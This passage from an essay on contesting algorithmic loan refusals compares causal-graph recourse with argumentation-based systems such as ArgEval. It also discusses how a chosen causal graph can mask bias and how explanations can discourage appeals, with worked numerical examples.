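| Received advice that worked | 251 | 184 |
| Received advice that failed | 90 | 252 |

The relaxed search helped fewer people even though it produced recommendations for more of them. It could ignore four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be among those four. All 436 of its recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a lender would have had no warning that most would fail. Some of the strict search's recommendations also failed, because the researchers had to estimate each graph's equations from only 128 data points.

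In a partly simulated loan study, more people received advice that worked when the search no longer required success under every graph in the set. When applicants could not change their savings directly and the set included eight graphs, the strict search found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people, while a search that required success under half of the graphs found advice for 202. When applicants could change their savings, the strict search with four graphs found advice for 937 people, and almost all of the advice worked. Li and colleagues recommend reporting which graphs a piece of advice fails under. They assume that the set contains the true graph and that there are no hidden common causes, so a lender with a wrong graph could still mislead people.

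Recourse treats the refusal as correct, so it doesn't give an applicant a way to contest the decision. If the lender has misread her expenses, she shouldn't have to save another $4,000 to make up for the lender's mistake.

### One refusal, contested in two ways

The applicant with high expenses might have had them because she paid a large dental bill. She could then agree that high expenses usually make default more likely, but object that her expenses this year are a poor guide to next year's.

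If a loan applicant could take a complaint about how the network treated her expenses to a panel that edits the lender's causal graph, the analysts would have no reason to delete the arrow from expenses to default, because it is correct. Removing it would make the network ignore expenses for everyone, including people who overspend every month. The analysts could split expenses into one-off and recurring ones, but the modeller would then need new data and would have to retrain the network, so this wouldn't settle her application soon.

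Other researchers let people challenge reasons instead of arrows. In computational argumentation, which represents a dispute as a network of arguments, each argument can support or attack another. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, describe a system called ArgEval that starts from a possible decision and attaches arguments for and against it. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own. A fixed formula adjusts that score according to its supporters and attackers:

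- If the attack is stronger: strength = base − base × (attack − support)
- If the support is stronger: strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

Suppose "approve the loan" has a base score of 0.5, and the lender approves anyone who ends at 0.5 or above. "Her income is high" supports approval with a strength of 0.4, and "her expenses are high" attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The result is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the lender refuses. She then adds the argument that the expenses came from a single bill, which attacks the argument about expenses:

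| Stage | Expenses are high | Income is high | Approve the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her challenge | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Her argument has a score of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Her argument has a score of 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

With a score of 0.5, her argument reverses the decision without any retraining. She can see which reason she defeated and by how much.

Leofante and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers classify contestable systems by what people can contest, who contests it and how. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, use this classification for a third approach, which changes the weight of each link between arguments. The three approaches compare as follows:

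| Question | Editing a causal graph | ArgEval | Changing the weights of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people contest? | Whether one variable may directly affect another | The reasons for a decision, their scores, when they apply, and the facts of a case | The final strength of an argument |
| Who contests it? | Experts who build, check or use the model | Users of the recommendations, who may be experts | Users with different preferences, or experts |
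| How? | They edit arrows and a modeller retrains the network | They edit arguments or facts and the system recalculates | They state the strength they want and an algorithm adjusts the weights |

Causal graphs have an advantage over arguments when an applicant objects to the lender considering a factor at all. If she complains that the lender used her native country, an injected graph can enforce a rule against using it. Arguments are better suited to objections that a generally sound reason doesn't apply to her. But they affect the outcome only if the lender bases its decision on them. If a neural network still makes the decision and the arguments only describe it, the lender could still refuse her after she refutes the reason it gave.

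### Correcting one case or the general rule

Most argumentation systems for language models apply a correction only to the case in hand. ArgEval instead uses policy documents to build one general set of arguments for each option, and attaches a condition to each argument. For brain tumours, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a brain area with a critical function or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of daily functioning. The system checks the conditions against each patient's details and keeps the arguments that apply.

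In the loan example, an analyst could add a general argument that high expenses count for less when most of the excess came from one bill. That argument would also help later applicants in the same position, even if they never appealed. Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They report that it was competitive with a reasoning language model, and that correcting its general arguments after a single case substantially improved its performance. A mistaken correction would also affect later cases, so a lender would need rules on who may make corrections, just as it would for a causal graph.

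*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes how a physician might use such a system. The system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. She adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the system recalculates and may recommend an alternative. The paper presents this mainly as a direction for research and lists several open questions, including whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than working without the system, and how easily people can find the mistakes.

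### Who scores the reasons

The loan decision above depends on whether the applicant's argument scores more or less than one third. The formula is transparent, but it doesn't determine that score. In ArgEval, a language model estimates the scores, and users can change them. An applicant might reasonably ask why she received a 0.3 instead of a 0.5, which the formula doesn't explain.

How well somebody presents an argument can also sway language models. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested this with real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). Two AI models argued opposite sides and a third acted as judge. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and more than 90% in the most extreme pairings. An applicant's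 chances shouldn't depend on whether she can afford a better advocate, even though judges should respond to good arguments.

ArgEval's general arguments reduce this risk because the system scores them from policy documents before it processes the applicant's case. She then only has to show that her bill meets the stated condition. The risk returns when she raises a reason that nobody anticipated, which is when she most needs someone to listen. A person could score each new reason, record why, and use the same score when the next applicant raises it.

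Yin and colleagues' method has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't require a reason for changing a weight. It calculates how sensitive the result is to each weight and changes the weights step by step until the result reaches the requested strength. In the loan example, reducing the weight on the attack from expenses from 1 to 0.6 would raise the result from 0.4 to 0.52 without the applicant saying anything about her dental bill. This is sensible for film recommendations, where a user's preferences justify giving acting more weight than writing. In a loan decision, somebody has to justify the new weight, because a lender could use the same calculation to refuse an applicant it didn't want.

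### A graph that excuses a biased model

A lender that draws its own causal graph can choose one that makes its model look fair. One common test of fairness is whether a woman would have received the same decision if she had been a man. Parafita and Vitrià (2020), in *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs*, show how to run this test with neural networks that represent a causal model. The tester infers the applicant's noise terms from her data, changes her sex, and then recalculates every variable that sex affects in the graph. Parafita and Vitrià take the graph as given, so the result depends on which graph the lender draws.

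Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender approves anyone who works at least 38 hours a week. Women in its data work 34 hours on average and men work 40. A woman who works 34 hours applies:

| Graph | Her hours if she had been a man | Decision as a woman | Decision as a man | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex affects weekly hours | 40 | Refused | Approved | Unfair |
| Sex does not affect weekly hours | 34 | Refused | Refused | Fair |

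The rule and the applicant are the same in both rows. The lender turns a failure into a pass by deleting one arrow from the graph used for testing.

An auditor could catch this version, because the second graph implies that hours don't differ between men and women unless something else connects sex and hours, and in the data hours do differ. The lender has a better defence if it keeps the arrow and argues that differences in working hours are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. That is a judgement about fairness, which data can't settle and on which a credit analyst has no special authority. The lender should state it openly as a policy, instead of presenting it as a technical feature of the graph, so that applicants and regulators can dispute it.

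An auditor should also compare approval and error rates for men and women, which she can do without a graph. Where experts disagree about an arrow, she can repeat the fairness test under each version of the graph. If the model passes only under the lender's preferred graph, the lender has to defend that graph before relying on the result.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Even an honest explanation may lead people to give up a challenge they could have won. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among those given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

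By contrast, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute much of this increase to participants feeling fairly treated. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

UCD Smurfit School presents these results as evidence that courts can use explanations to strengthen trust and legitimacy. But a clear explanation can make people feel respected even when the decision is wrong. Discouraging appeals is good if they have no grounds, but the averages don't show whether explanations discouraged weak appeals or strong ones. The participants also responded to an imaginary ruling, so people who stand to lose money or a home might respond differently.

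A refused loan applicant who receives a neat causal graph, with a note that experts approved every arrow, may conclude that there is nothing left to contest, even if the lender recorded her income wrongly. The lender would then see fewer complaints and might take this as evidence that its decisions had improved. It should send her the data it used about her along with the graph, and tell her how to correct any errors and who will review her case.

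To test whether a causal graph helps people hold a lender to account, researchers could plant errors in some of the lender's decisions. They would give some participants a causal graph, others a plain list of reasons and others no explanation, then compare how often each group appealed against the wrong decisions and the correct ones. An explanation that helps should reduce appeals against correct decisions without reducing appeals against wrong ones.
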